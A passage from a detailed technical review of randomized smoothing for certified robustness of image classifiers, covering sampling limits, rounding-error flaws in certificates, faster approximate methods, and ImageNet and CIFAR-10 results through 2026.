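Suppose that 99,000 of the 100,000 fresh votes go to A, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The bound is then p_A ≥ 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) ≈ 2.29, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29 ≈ 0.57. If p_A were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 0.58, so sampling uncertainty reduces the radius by less than 2%.

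CERTIFY sets p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, instead of estimating it, which reduces the radius formula to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This is simple, but when the remaining votes are spread over many classes, it gives a smaller radius than the full formula or no certificate at all. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.05, the full formula gives a radius of 0.76σ, whereas CERTIFY abstains because A has no majority.

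The samples in step 2 must be fresh because the first 100 votes have already influenced the choice of class. Suppose f labels exactly half of all noisy copies "panda" and half "bear", so that no valid certificate exists. If the class is fixed before the 100,000 votes are drawn, the chance that its bound exceeds one half is at most α. If the same votes were used both to choose the class and to test it, an unusually high count for either class would produce a false certificate, with probability up to 2α. A wrong guess in step 1 does less harm, because the guessed class then usually fails to reach a majority in step 2 and CERTIFY abstains.

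The failure probability α covers only the chance that unrepresentative random samples produce a false certificate. It applies to each image separately, so with α = 0.001, one should allow for about ten false certificates over 10,000 test images. It does not cover misclassification, since CERTIFY can correctly certify that g calls a panda a bear everywhere within a distance of 0.57 from the image. The guarantee also assumes that the adversary cannot predict the noise.

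The certificate describes g, which nobody can evaluate exactly. Someone who receives the perturbed image x + δ therefore runs PREDICT on it, and PREDICT can also fail. If certification and PREDICT each use α = 0.001, the probability that the certificate at x is false or that PREDICT returns a class other than g(x + δ) is at most 0.002.

### The ceiling on the radius

Even if f returns A for every possible input, so that the true radius is infinite, a finite sample can prove only a finite radius. When all n votes agree, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p for which pⁿ = α. Hence p_A ≥ α^(1/n), and the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

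R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993, which gives R_max ≈ 3.8σ. For any network, that is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 3.8 at σ = 1. The table shows how this maximum changes with n, along with the radius for an image on which 99% of the votes go to A.

| Samples n | Ceiling, all votes agree | Radius at σ = 0.25, 99% of votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.34 |
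| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 0.58 |
| 10,000,000 | 4.83σ | 0.58 |

The ceiling rises slowly because the tail of the normal distribution is thin. For large n, 1 − α^(1/n) is about ln(1/α)/n, so taking ten times as many samples reduces the probability left for other classes tenfold. But the normal tail beyond z shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2), so the ceiling, in units of σ, grows only like √(2 ln n). A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes (Cohen and colleagues give the order of magnitude, 10⁵), 5σ takes 24 million and 6σ takes 7 billion. At the speed of their ImageNet experiments, certifying a single image at 6σ would take one graphics card about three months.

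The ceiling depends even less on α. With n = 100,000, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers it only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Because neither n nor α changes the ceiling much, a larger radius has to come from a larger σ.

### Forcing an abstention

An adversary who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the class that g returns, but can make PREDICT abstain. Cohen and colleagues note that the adversary can do this by finding a perturbation slightly shorter than R for which A gets just over half of the votes and B just under half. The smoothed classifier still returns A there, but PREDICT cannot confirm this with a modest number of samples, so it abstains.

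The shift bound gives the width of the vulnerable zone. For the worst classifier, A has probability Φ(s/σ) at a distance s inside the edge of the certified ball. With 100 samples, PREDICT needs 67% of the votes, which corresponds to s = 0.44σ, or 0.11 at σ = 0.25. For the image with a certified radius of 0.57, perturbations longer than about 0.46 could make PREDICT abstain about half the time or more. With 10,000 samples, the zone is about 0.01 wide.

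Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A keeps a margin over the other classes. Subtracting σΦ⁻¹(q) from the radius guarantees that A keeps a probability of at least q. With 10,000 samples, PREDICT returns A in about 99.9% of runs if A has a probability of 53.2%, and guaranteeing that probability reduces the radius from 0.57 to 0.55. Whether this is worth doing depends on the application, since an abstention is harmless if a person then looks at the image but may do harm in a vehicle that has to act.

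### Rounding errors that break the proof

The theorem assumes real numbers and exactly Gaussian noise, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a simple example in which smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around a point even though an adversarial example lies at distance 0.8. The paper also uses this limited precision to produce false certificates for CIFAR-10.

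A toy case shows how finite precision can do this. Suppose a computer generates noise only in multiples of 0.01. Every noisy copy of the input 0 is then a multiple of 0.01, while the noisy copies of the input 0.003 all fall between multiples. If the base classifier f returns A for multiples of 0.01 and B for everything else, it returns A for all 100,000 noisy copies of 0, and CERTIFY returns a radius of 3.8σ. Yet g returns B only 0.003 away. With real Gaussian noise, the two distributions of noisy copies would overlap almost completely, and no f could tell them apart. Actual floating-point numbers are spaced far more finely than in this example, but the theorem is supposed to hold for every f, including contrived ones like this.

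The remedy of Voráček and Hein works for quantized inputs, such as images whose pixels take one of 256 levels. It assumes only access to a fair coin and is essentially as fast as ordinary smoothing. On the image classifiers they tested, the sound certificates were very similar to the unsound ones. So the flaw matters mainly when the base classifier was built to exploit it, and the published radii for ordinary networks are probably about right. A user who cannot trust the network's supplier has more reason to use the sound version.

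Rounding can also inflate the radius when a computer evaluates a formula for it. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked certificates of this kind for linear classifiers and for a neural network verifier. They moved from the input towards the decision boundary by the computed radius, then searched many neighbouring floating-point values for one that changed the class. When they measured the perturbation's size with ordinary software, the attack succeeded on more than half of their random linear classifiers and on up to 15% of inputs to a network for handwritten digits. Some attacks still succeeded, though fewer, when the perturbation had to be provably within the computed radius.

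Reporting a slightly smaller radius does not reliably fix the problem. The error depends on the number of input coordinates and operations, and Jin and colleagues could still attack some certificates after subtracting 0.1 from the radius. They propose interval arithmetic, in which the computer carries a lower and an upper limit through each operation, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up, and reports the final lower limit as the radius. They did not attack smoothing itself. For CERTIFY, their remedy would protect the step from the vote count to the radius, but the noise would still need Voráček and Hein's treatment.

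### The cost, and how to stop early

In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on one graphics card, and a CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds. Nearly all of this time is spent running f. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, calculate that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at this speed takes more than 1,500 hours, which helps explain why Cohen and colleagues certified only 500. Certification is still slow on faster hardware because the networks have grown too. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, needed 123.5 seconds per image for a vision transformer on an A100, a data-centre processor. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a credit-card-sized computer, even a small CIFAR-10 network took 691 seconds.

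The safest way to save time is to stop sampling once the votes are clear. A plain Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't allow this, because each check made while waiting for a favourable result is another chance for error. Confidence sequences, which Voráček applied to smoothing in 2024, solve this with bounds that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, confidence sequences reduced the time from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet and from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and the guarantee for each image stayed intact. Three methods from 2026 replace most or all of the sampling at test time, but each gives up part of that guarantee.

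### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Lin and colleagues run the network once on the clean image and calculate how noise would affect its output. They treat every layer except the last as linear near x, so Gaussian noise on the input becomes Gaussian variation in the class scores. To this they add an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights. A formula called the Laplace bridge turns the resulting Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. They then draw 100,000 of these lists, count how often A has the highest probability, and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound and the usual radius formula to the count. Drawing the lists takes very little compute because it does not involve the network.

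The time per image falls from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet and from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10. On the Raspberry Pi it falls from 691 to 1.4 seconds, a factor of 494.

The confidence bound, however, now applies to draws from the Dirichlet distribution instead of votes by f. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet is close to the distribution it replaces if the class scores vary little under noise, but they do not reduce the radius to account for this error or for the error from treating the network as linear. The linear approximation is meant for small noise, whereas at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image typically has length 28.

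Their own results suggest that the error is large. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5 certifies no images at radius 1.0, while Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reports that 75.2% of images are correctly classified and certified at that radius. Guaranteeing a radius of 1.0 with this formula requires p_A ≥ 0.977. CERTIFY with 100,000 samples would certify almost any image that clearly meets this condition, and it certified none. The reported radii therefore cannot be valid lower bounds based on the same kind of network's votes under noise. They aren't certificates for the smoothed classifier g, though they may still be useful as a fast robustness score.

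### A surrogate network that predicts the vote

RRISE, a method by Park and colleagues, moves the sampling to a preparation phase. For every training image, they run f on up to 10,000 noisy copies and store each class's share of the votes. They then retrain the last layer of a copy of f to predict these shares from the clean image. At test time, a single run of this surrogate network estimates both the class and p_A.

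The surrogate's estimate of p_A may be too high, so they measure its errors on a separate set of calibration images. For each image, they subtract a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A from the surrogate's estimate. They choose an offset at least as large as most of these differences and subtract it from every later estimate before computing the radius. This is a form of conformal prediction, which uses past errors on similar data to bound future ones. If a new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the corrected estimate is a valid lower bound on p_A with a chosen probability.

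That probability is an average over images, so the bound can fail much more often for some kinds of image than for others. Adversarially perturbed images are a further problem because they do not come from the calibration distribution, and the surrogate that classifies them is an ordinary network without smoothing. The certificate at the clean image x implies that g would return the same class at x + δ, but the surrogate may return a different one.

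One run replaces 10,000, and on CIFAR-10 the computation saved exceeds that used in preparation after about 50,000 images, or around 200,000 when compared with methods that stop sampling early. Park and colleagues report certified accuracies within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling on four image sets, but they allow a total failure probability of 25% in this comparison. At 1%, the offset grows to 0.40 on CIFAR-10. The corrected estimate of p_A can then never exceed 0.60, which limits the radius to 0.25σ. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the offset is 0.76, and no image can get a positive radius. Yet the reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 33.91% at every failure level, including 1%. It seems to have been calculated without the offset, so the close match with ordinary sampling is little evidence of how the calibrated certificates perform.

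### Proxy certificates

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the certificate with a yes-or-no test at a fixed radius r. They choose the class by majority vote over 50 noisy copies of the image, then run the network on one more noisy copy. If the network's score for that class on the extra copy exceeds a threshold, the prediction passes.

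To set the threshold, they run the full certificate once on 200 to 500 unlabelled calibration images. Only images that fail the full certificate can lead to a false approval, so they choose the lowest threshold at which such images pass the quick test rarely enough. The limit on this pass rate must allow for an adversary perturbing an image to raise its chance of approval. This chance is a probability under Gaussian noise, so the shift bound from the tight-radius proof limits how much the perturbation can raise it. To keep false approvals under attack to at most 5%, the rate on clean images must stay below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), which is 2.7% for r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5.

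Unlike RRISE's guarantee, this one covers perturbed inputs, as long as the clean originals resemble the calibration images. On average, at most 5% of future inputs will have a flipped prediction that the test approves. This limit again does not apply to any particular image or class. The 5% is a share of all inputs, so if the test approves 56% of them, false approvals could make up about 9% of the approved predictions.

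On ImageNet with r = 0.14, the certification step takes one run of the network instead of 1,950. Including the vote for the class, the total falls from 2,000 runs to 51. The test approves 56% of the images, whereas the full certificate approves 70%. The gap grows with the radius, and at r = 0.5 the test approves 29% and the full certificate 55%. At r = 0.75 the basic method approves nothing, because the permitted rate on clean images is below 0.1% and 500 calibration images are too few to establish a rate that low. A version that draws 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image can reach this radius.

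Zargarbashi and colleagues also describe a fallback mode, which runs the full certificate whenever the quick test rejects an image. It approves 72% of the images at r = 0.14, slightly more than the full certificate because of the false approvals, but is only 2.4 times as fast. For a radius this small, ordinary CERTIFY can also need few samples. It must show that p_A ≥ 0.61, and about 77 votes out of 100 fresh samples are enough at α = 0.001. Guessing the class takes another 100 samples, so a clear image takes 200 runs and keeps its individual guarantee.

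## The 2019 experiments on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Cohen and colleagues tested their certificate on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet they trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, at noise levels σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00. For CIFAR-10 they trained a 110-layer ResNet at the same levels and at σ = 0.12. They trained each network on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ that CERTIFY later used, and also applied the usual random crops and mirror flips. Training on ImageNet took about three days on four graphics cards.

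Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter ran CERTIFY with 100,000 samples and α = 0.001. On CIFAR-10 they certified all 10,000 test images, which takes about 42 hours per noise level on one graphics card. On ImageNet they certified every 100th validation image, 500 in all. They added the noise to pixel values between 0 and 1, before rescaling the colours for the network, so the radii are measured on that 0-to-1 scale.

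### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The table gives the percentage of the 500 images that Cohen and colleagues classified correctly and certified at each L2 radius. Clean accuracy is the percentage classified correctly without perturbation, with abstentions counted as errors.

| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
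| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

With the best σ for each radius, the certified accuracy is 49% at 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. No single classifier achieves all four figures. Only the σ = 1.00 model reaches 12% at radius 3.0, and it classifies just 44% of clean images correctly and certifies 38% at radius 0.5 instead of 49%.

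Doubling the noise level σ doubles the radius that a given top-class probability certifies, but fewer images reach that probability. A radius of 2σ, for example, requires a top-class probability of at least 0.977, whatever σ is. For the three models, with σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, this radius is 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, and the certified accuracies at those radii are 49%, 37% and 19%.

Each model's certified accuracy declines gradually as the radius grows, then drops to zero at the sampling ceiling of 3.81σ, which is 0.95, 1.90 and 3.81 for the three models. At σ = 0.50, 29% of the images still have a certificate at radius 1.5, which requires a top-class probability above 0.998, and none can have one beyond 1.90. A zero in the table therefore means that 100,000 samples were too few to rule out adversarial examples at that radius, whether or not any exist.

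A summary table near the beginning of the paper wrongly attributes the 19% at radius 2.0 to the σ = 0.50 model, with a clean accuracy of 57%. That model's ceiling is 1.90 with this number of samples, so it cannot certify anything at radius 2.0. The full results show 0% for it at that radius and 19% for the σ = 1.00 model, whose clean accuracy is 44%.

PREDICT's accuracy is slightly higher than the figures in the clean column. At σ = 0.25, PREDICT with 10,000 samples was right on 69% of images, compared with 67% for CERTIFY, probably because PREDICT can return a class that lacks an absolute majority. With 100 samples it was still right on 65%, because most of its abstentions were on images that the smoothed classifier got wrong.

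For comparison, Cohen and colleagues trained the same architecture without noise and attacked it with DeepFool, which looks for a small L2 perturbation that changes the prediction. The accuracy left after an attack is an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower it. They report that the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on its robust accuracy, was substantially higher than this upper bound.

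### What these radii mean in pixels

A radius of 0.5 covers a change of 127 levels to one colour value, about 12 levels to each of a hundred values, or about 4 levels to each of a thousand. Turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values and has an L2 norm of √3, or about 1.73, which is more than the σ = 0.25 model can certify for any image.

An adversary can also spread the change over the whole picture. In a 224 × 224 photograph, a radius of 0.5 allows a change of about one third of an intensity level per value, a radius of 1.0 allows about two thirds, and even a radius of 3.0 allows only about two levels. Stored images have only whole levels, so in practice the adversary could change about 16,000 of the 150,528 values by one level at radius 0.5, and about 65,000 at radius 1.0.

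The same radius allows a larger change per value in a smaller image. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 allows every value to change by 2.3 levels, and a radius of 1.0 allows 4.6.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 results follow the same pattern at smaller radii (again in percent).

| σ | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
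| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 22 | 14 |

On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is 22%, compared with 37% on ImageNet, even though CIFAR-10 has only 10 classes and ImageNet has 1,000. This is partly because a large photograph stays recognizable under noise that makes a 32 × 32 image unrecognizable.

### The first certified ImageNet classifier

Lecuyer and colleagues built the first certified ImageNet classifier in 2018 from a pretrained Inception-v3 network, which classified 77.5% of images correctly without a defence. They placed an autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its input, in front of Inception and added the noise after the autoencoder's first layer. They then fine-tuned Inception for 20,000 steps on the autoencoder's output. One version had a clean accuracy of 68.3% and a certified accuracy of 59% at radius 0.09. A version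 with more noise had a clean accuracy of 57.7% and a certified accuracy of 40% at radius 0.2.

A certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 was a large advance on this, and most of the gain seems to have come from the tight bound. The formula that Lecuyer and colleagues used to set their noise gives a noise level σ of about 0.25 for their first version. The least noisy ImageNet model of Cohen and colleagues had a matching noise level and nearly the same clean accuracy, 67%. But the older bound never exceeds 0.57σ, so at σ = 0.25 it cannot certify a radius above 0.14 for any network, however confident its predictions.

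The older bound can certify a radius of 0.5 only if σ is at least 0.88. For the σ = 1.00 model of Cohen and colleagues, it also requires a top-class probability of at least 0.956. The tight radius for an image with that probability is 1.70, which between 19% and 26% of images reach in the ImageNet table. The older bound would therefore have certified at most 26% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for the tight bound. The gain over the Rényi bound of Li and colleagues, which was already close to the tight one, was smaller.

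The training method was less new. Lecuyer and colleagues had already trained with noise and found that certified accuracy was close to zero without it. On ImageNet, they had adapted a finished classifier, while Cohen and colleagues trained the whole classifier on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues did not test the effect of this change separately, and the clean accuracies show no sign of a large benefit. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network that Lecuyer and colleagues trained with a noise level of about 0.25 had a clean accuracy of 87%, ten points above the corresponding model of Cohen and colleagues. These comparisons are rough, because the architectures differ and Lecuyer and colleagues added the noise after the first layer.

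### Comparison with a certified network

On CIFAR-10, the strongest competitor to smoothing was the method of Wong and colleagues, which computes an upper bound on the worst loss that any perturbation in the ball can cause and trains the network to minimize this bound. With this deterministic certificate, their residual network had a certified accuracy of 52% at radius 0.14 and a clean accuracy of 61%. A cascade, in which each further network handles only the images that the earlier ones could not certify, raised the certified accuracy to 58.6% but lowered the clean accuracy to 58.8%. The smoothed classifier with σ = 0.12 did better, with a clean accuracy of 83% and a certified accuracy of 60% at the larger radius of 0.25.

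Cohen and colleagues also made a direct comparison. They took three residual networks that Wong and colleagues had released, trained for radii of about 0.04, 0.14 and 0.57, and used binary search to find the largest radius that the method could certify for each test image. Against these they ran two smoothed classifiers, one with a larger residual network as its base and one with the same small architecture that Wong and colleagues had used. (The main text gives the larger network 110 layers, while the appendix says 20.)

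Smoothing with the larger network had a higher certified accuracy than each of the three comparison networks at every radius. Smoothing with the small network also had a higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii, so the ability to use a bigger network is only part of the advantage.

Cohen and colleagues attribute the rest to a problem that Wong and colleagues had described themselves. In a two-layer network, for example, the bound on the worst loss includes the radius multiplied by a term that grows with the size of the weights. Minimizing the bound pushes the weights towards zero, and many of the network's filters end up exactly at zero. The base classifier of a smoothed classifier has no such constraint, so it can use its full capacity.

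The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The two methods differ in both training and certificates, and a conservative bound may also fail to certify robustness that a network has. Despite its advantage, smoothing requires slow sampling and has a small chance of producing false certificates, and the method of Wong and colleagues avoids both problems.

Smoothing also outperformed a method by Tsuzuku and colleagues on photographs of house numbers and a method by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10. These results are weaker evidence because the smoothed classifiers used larger networks than the other methods, and no experiment compared them using networks of equal size.

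### Approximate certified accuracy and sampling error

The figures for the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues are approximate certified accuracies. They count every image for which CERTIFY returned the correct class and a large enough radius, including any false certificates. The true certified accuracy leaves the false ones out, and Cohen and colleagues prove a lower bound for it. If the approximate certified accuracy on m images is a, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true value is at least

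(a − α − √(2α(1 − α) · ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)) / (1 − α).

The first α subtracts the expected share of false certificates, and the next two terms allow for the chance that there are more. For a = 0.49, m = 500 and α = ρ = 0.001, the bound is 0.480, so the correction is one percentage point. For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images it is about 0.2 points. Cohen and colleagues considered the difference negligible and reported the approximate values. Salman and colleagues, who later raised the certified accuracy with the same two architectures, did the same.

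Using only 500 images causes more uncertainty than the false certificates do. If the images are treated as a random sample, the 49% at radius 0.5 has a standard error of √(0.49 × 0.51/500), or 2.2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 53%. The interval for the 12% at radius 3.0 is about 9% to 15%. The CIFAR-10 figures, which use twenty times as many images, are accurate to about one percentage point.

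A sample of 500 images is large enough to show that smoothing certifies a substantial share of ImageNet at radius 0.5, and that this share is far below the clean accuracy. It is too small to reliably rank noise levels with similar results. At radius 0.5, the σ = 0.25 model leads the σ = 0.50 model by 49% to 46%, or about 15 images. Because both models were tested on the same images, the significance of this lead depends on how often either model certified an image that the other did not. If that happened on more than about 58 images, a lead of 15 could easily be due to chance, but the published totals don't include this count. The sample is also too small to estimate certified accuracy for a particular class, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

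## Training the base classifier and choosing the noise level

Most of the progress on ImageNet since 2019 has come from training base classifiers to classify noisy images correctly more often, because the radius formula is already tight and more samples hardly increase the certified radius.

### Why an ordinary network fails under noise

A network trained only on clean images makes a very poor base classifier. When Lin and colleagues smoothed one with σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, CERTIFY returned the correct class for 0.4% of the images, even at radius zero. Training with noise raised this to 56.5%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the figure from 8.4%, which is worse than random guessing, to 63.4%.

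The theorem still holds for a network trained without noise, but it gives no useful certificate. The noisy copies lie far from the original photograph, and ordinary training includes no images like them, so f does not learn to classify them correctly. Its votes are scattered across classes or agree on a wrong one.

The obvious remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the training images. Let F be the score between 0 and 1 that the network gives the correct class on a noisy copy. The developer wants a high average score over all noisy copies, which means a small value of −ln E[F]. Noise training instead draws a fresh noisy copy at each step and lowers −ln F for that copy, so over many steps it lowers E[−ln F]. By Jensen's inequality,

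−ln E[F] ≤ E[−ln F].

Noise training therefore lowers the average loss under noise, which is an upper bound on the smoothed classifier's loss. Lowering this bound far enough forces the smoothed classifier's loss down too. The attack described earlier used the same average loss but tried to raise it, which may leave the smoothed classifier's loss unchanged.

A low average loss on the noisy copies of an image also guarantees that the correct class wins the vote by a wide margin. If f misclassifies a copy, the correct class has a score of at most ½, so the loss on that copy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The share of wrong votes is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69. An average loss of 0.015 guarantees the correct class at least 97.8% of the votes, which corresponds to a radius of about 2σ.

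A newer architecture by itself does little to improve certified accuracy. The noise-trained vision transformer of Lin and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 45.4% at radius 0.5 and 34.6% at radius 1.0, while the ResNet-50 from 2019 had 46% and 37% at the same noise level.

### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Salman and colleagues improved the training with SmoothAdv, which shifts each training image with a short version of their attack on smoothed classifiers, using up to eight noise samples. It then adds the same noise samples to the shifted image and trains f on the results.

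The worst-case half-space from the radius proof may explain why training at shifted images can help, even though the certificate depends only on the votes at the clean image. If the correct class has probability 0.99 at the clean image, its loss there is only 0.01, and training has little left to correct. A shift of length σ toward the boundary lowers the probability to 0.908 and raises the loss almost tenfold. Training at the shifted image therefore keeps pushing the boundary away after ordinary noise training has nearly stopped. This is only a heuristic, because real decision regions are not half-spaces. The guarantee does not depend on it, since CERTIFY computes the radius after training in the usual way.

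With the same ResNet-50 as in the 2019 experiments, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks f instead of the smoothed classifier, gave noticeably worse certificates. But SmoothAdv with a ten-step attack and eight noise samples needs 88 passes through the network for each training image, compared with one for noise training.

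On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues also tried pretraining and additional unlabelled images. Together these raised certified accuracy from 73% to 81% at radius 0.25 and from 58% to 63% at radius 0.5. At radius 1.0 and above they made almost no difference.

Other groups looked for training methods that take less computation because they don't need an attack during training. Jeong and Shin penalized differences between the network's outputs on different noisy copies of an image, and MACER directly maximized an estimate of the certified radius. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, compared these methods with SmoothAdv and several others, including ensembles of networks. None of the classifiers trained without extra data had a certified accuracy above 57% at radius 0.5.

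### Putting a denoiser in front of the classifier

Training with noise produces a special-purpose network, and users of a commercial image service cannot retrain the service's network. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser, a second network that removes Gaussian noise, in front of it. The base classifier f is then the denoiser followed by the original classifier. The theorem holds for any f, so the certificate applies to this combination without a new proof.

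Attackers soon broke several earlier defences that also cleaned images before classifying them. Those defences tried to remove the adversarial perturbation, which an attacker can redesign to survive the cleaning. A denoiser for smoothing only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender adds, and the attacker cannot change the distribution of that noise.

A denoiser can learn to reproduce the clean image pixel by pixel. But small pixel errors may greatly affect the classifier's output, so Salman and colleagues also trained denoisers to preserve the label that the classifier gives the clean image. This training requires the classifier's gradients. When they could only query the classifier, they used the gradients of other pretrained networks instead.

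On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 4% at radius 0.5. A denoiser raised this to 33% with full access to the classifier and to 31% with queries alone. Noise training did much better in the same study, reaching 52% at radius 0.5. At radius 1.0, it reached 39%, compared with 14% for the best denoiser. The denoising method was also applied to image services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

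### Diffusion models as denoisers

Two years later, much better denoisers were available from image generation. A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. During training it receives images of the form

√a · x + √(1 − a) · Z,

where Z is standard Gaussian noise and the number a falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number rises. The model learns to recover x at every step.

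Carlini and colleagues used such a model to denoise images for smoothing. Dividing the expression by √a gives x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation √((1 − a)/a). To match a noise level σ, one therefore looks for the step at which

σ² = (1 − a)/a.

Here σ must be on the diffusion model's pixel scale, which runs from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, so every distance is twice as large. A noise level of 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1, and the matching step has a = ½. The procedure multiplies the noisy image by √½ (about 0.71), runs the denoiser once at that step and passes the result to the classifier. Carlini and colleagues trained no models for their ImageNet results. They combined a public diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT, a public classifier with 305 million parameters that classifies 88.6% of clean images correctly.

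The combination had a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best, and 54.3% at radius 1.0. Its clean accuracy was 82.8%. Its advantage disappeared at larger radii, and at radius 3.0 its certified accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 20% for SmoothAdv.

Carlini and colleagues suspect that under very strong noise the denoiser invents content that belongs to another class. They also drew only 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image, whereas most earlier work drew 100,000, and the smaller sample makes large radii harder to certify. To certify radius 3.0 at σ = 1.00 with a failure probability of 0.001, at least 9,997 of 10,000 votes must agree, but with 100,000 samples about 99,900 are enough. An image with 0.08% wrong votes therefore usually passes only with 100,000 samples, while one with 0.15% fails with either number.

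Running the denoiser once worked better than the usual gradual process. Each step of the gradual process adds fresh noise and destroys information about the original image, so the result has sharp details that may be wrong. A single step returns a blurry but mostly faithful picture. A deterministic version of the gradual process, which adds no fresh noise, did better still. At σ = 1.00 on CIFAR-10, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it required running the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy.

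Part of diffusion models' gain over older denoisers also comes from training on many noise levels. When Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 diffusion model only on noise with σ = 0.5, a standard classifier correctly classified 60.1% of the images the model denoised at that level. Training on the full range of noise levels raised this to 72.3%.

The ImageNet comparison is not entirely fair to the older methods, because BEiT was trained on more images than ImageNet contains. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, reran the method with a smaller classifier whose clean accuracy was 81.35%. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 71.1% to 61.0%, only four points above the best earlier result, so much of the improvement came from the classifier.

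### Denoising and classifying in one network

Running a large diffusion model on every noisy copy is slow. Lei and colleagues needed almost four minutes per image with 10,000 samples on one data-centre graphics card. Later variants denoise each copy several times and take a vote among the results. In Lei and colleagues' tests, one variant, DensePure, took 52 minutes per image and reached 64.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

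Lei and colleagues replaced the two networks with one, called rRCM, which never reconstructs the clean image. They first trained it without labels on pairs of noisy images, each made by adding the same noise draw to one image at two slightly different strengths. The network learns to give the two noisy versions similar internal representations and to keep these apart from the representations of other images. Since this holds for each pair of neighbouring noise levels, the representation of a very noisy image ends up close to that of the clean one. They then trained the network with class labels at one fixed σ to give confident, consistent predictions on different noisy copies of an image.

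The largest version had a certified accuracy of 64.0% at radius 0.5, 51.2% at radius 1.0 and 32.6% at radius 2.0. It took 101 seconds per image for 100,000 samples, which made it about 23 times as fast per noisy copy as the diffusion method. Lei and colleagues trained it on ImageNet alone, and its accuracy was still rising with network and batch size.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet since 2019

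The table gives the results of the two main training methods of 2019 and the best figure found up to 2026 for each radius. An ensemble that Yang and others trained in 2021 has the best figure at radius 3.0, according to the comparison by Carlini and colleagues.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | σ | Method | Base classifier | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.25 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet |
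| 0.5 | 56% | 0.25 | Salman and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet |
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 0.25 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Diffusion model and BEiT | ImageNet and a larger set |
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.50 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet |
| 1.0 | 43% | 0.50 | Salman and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet |
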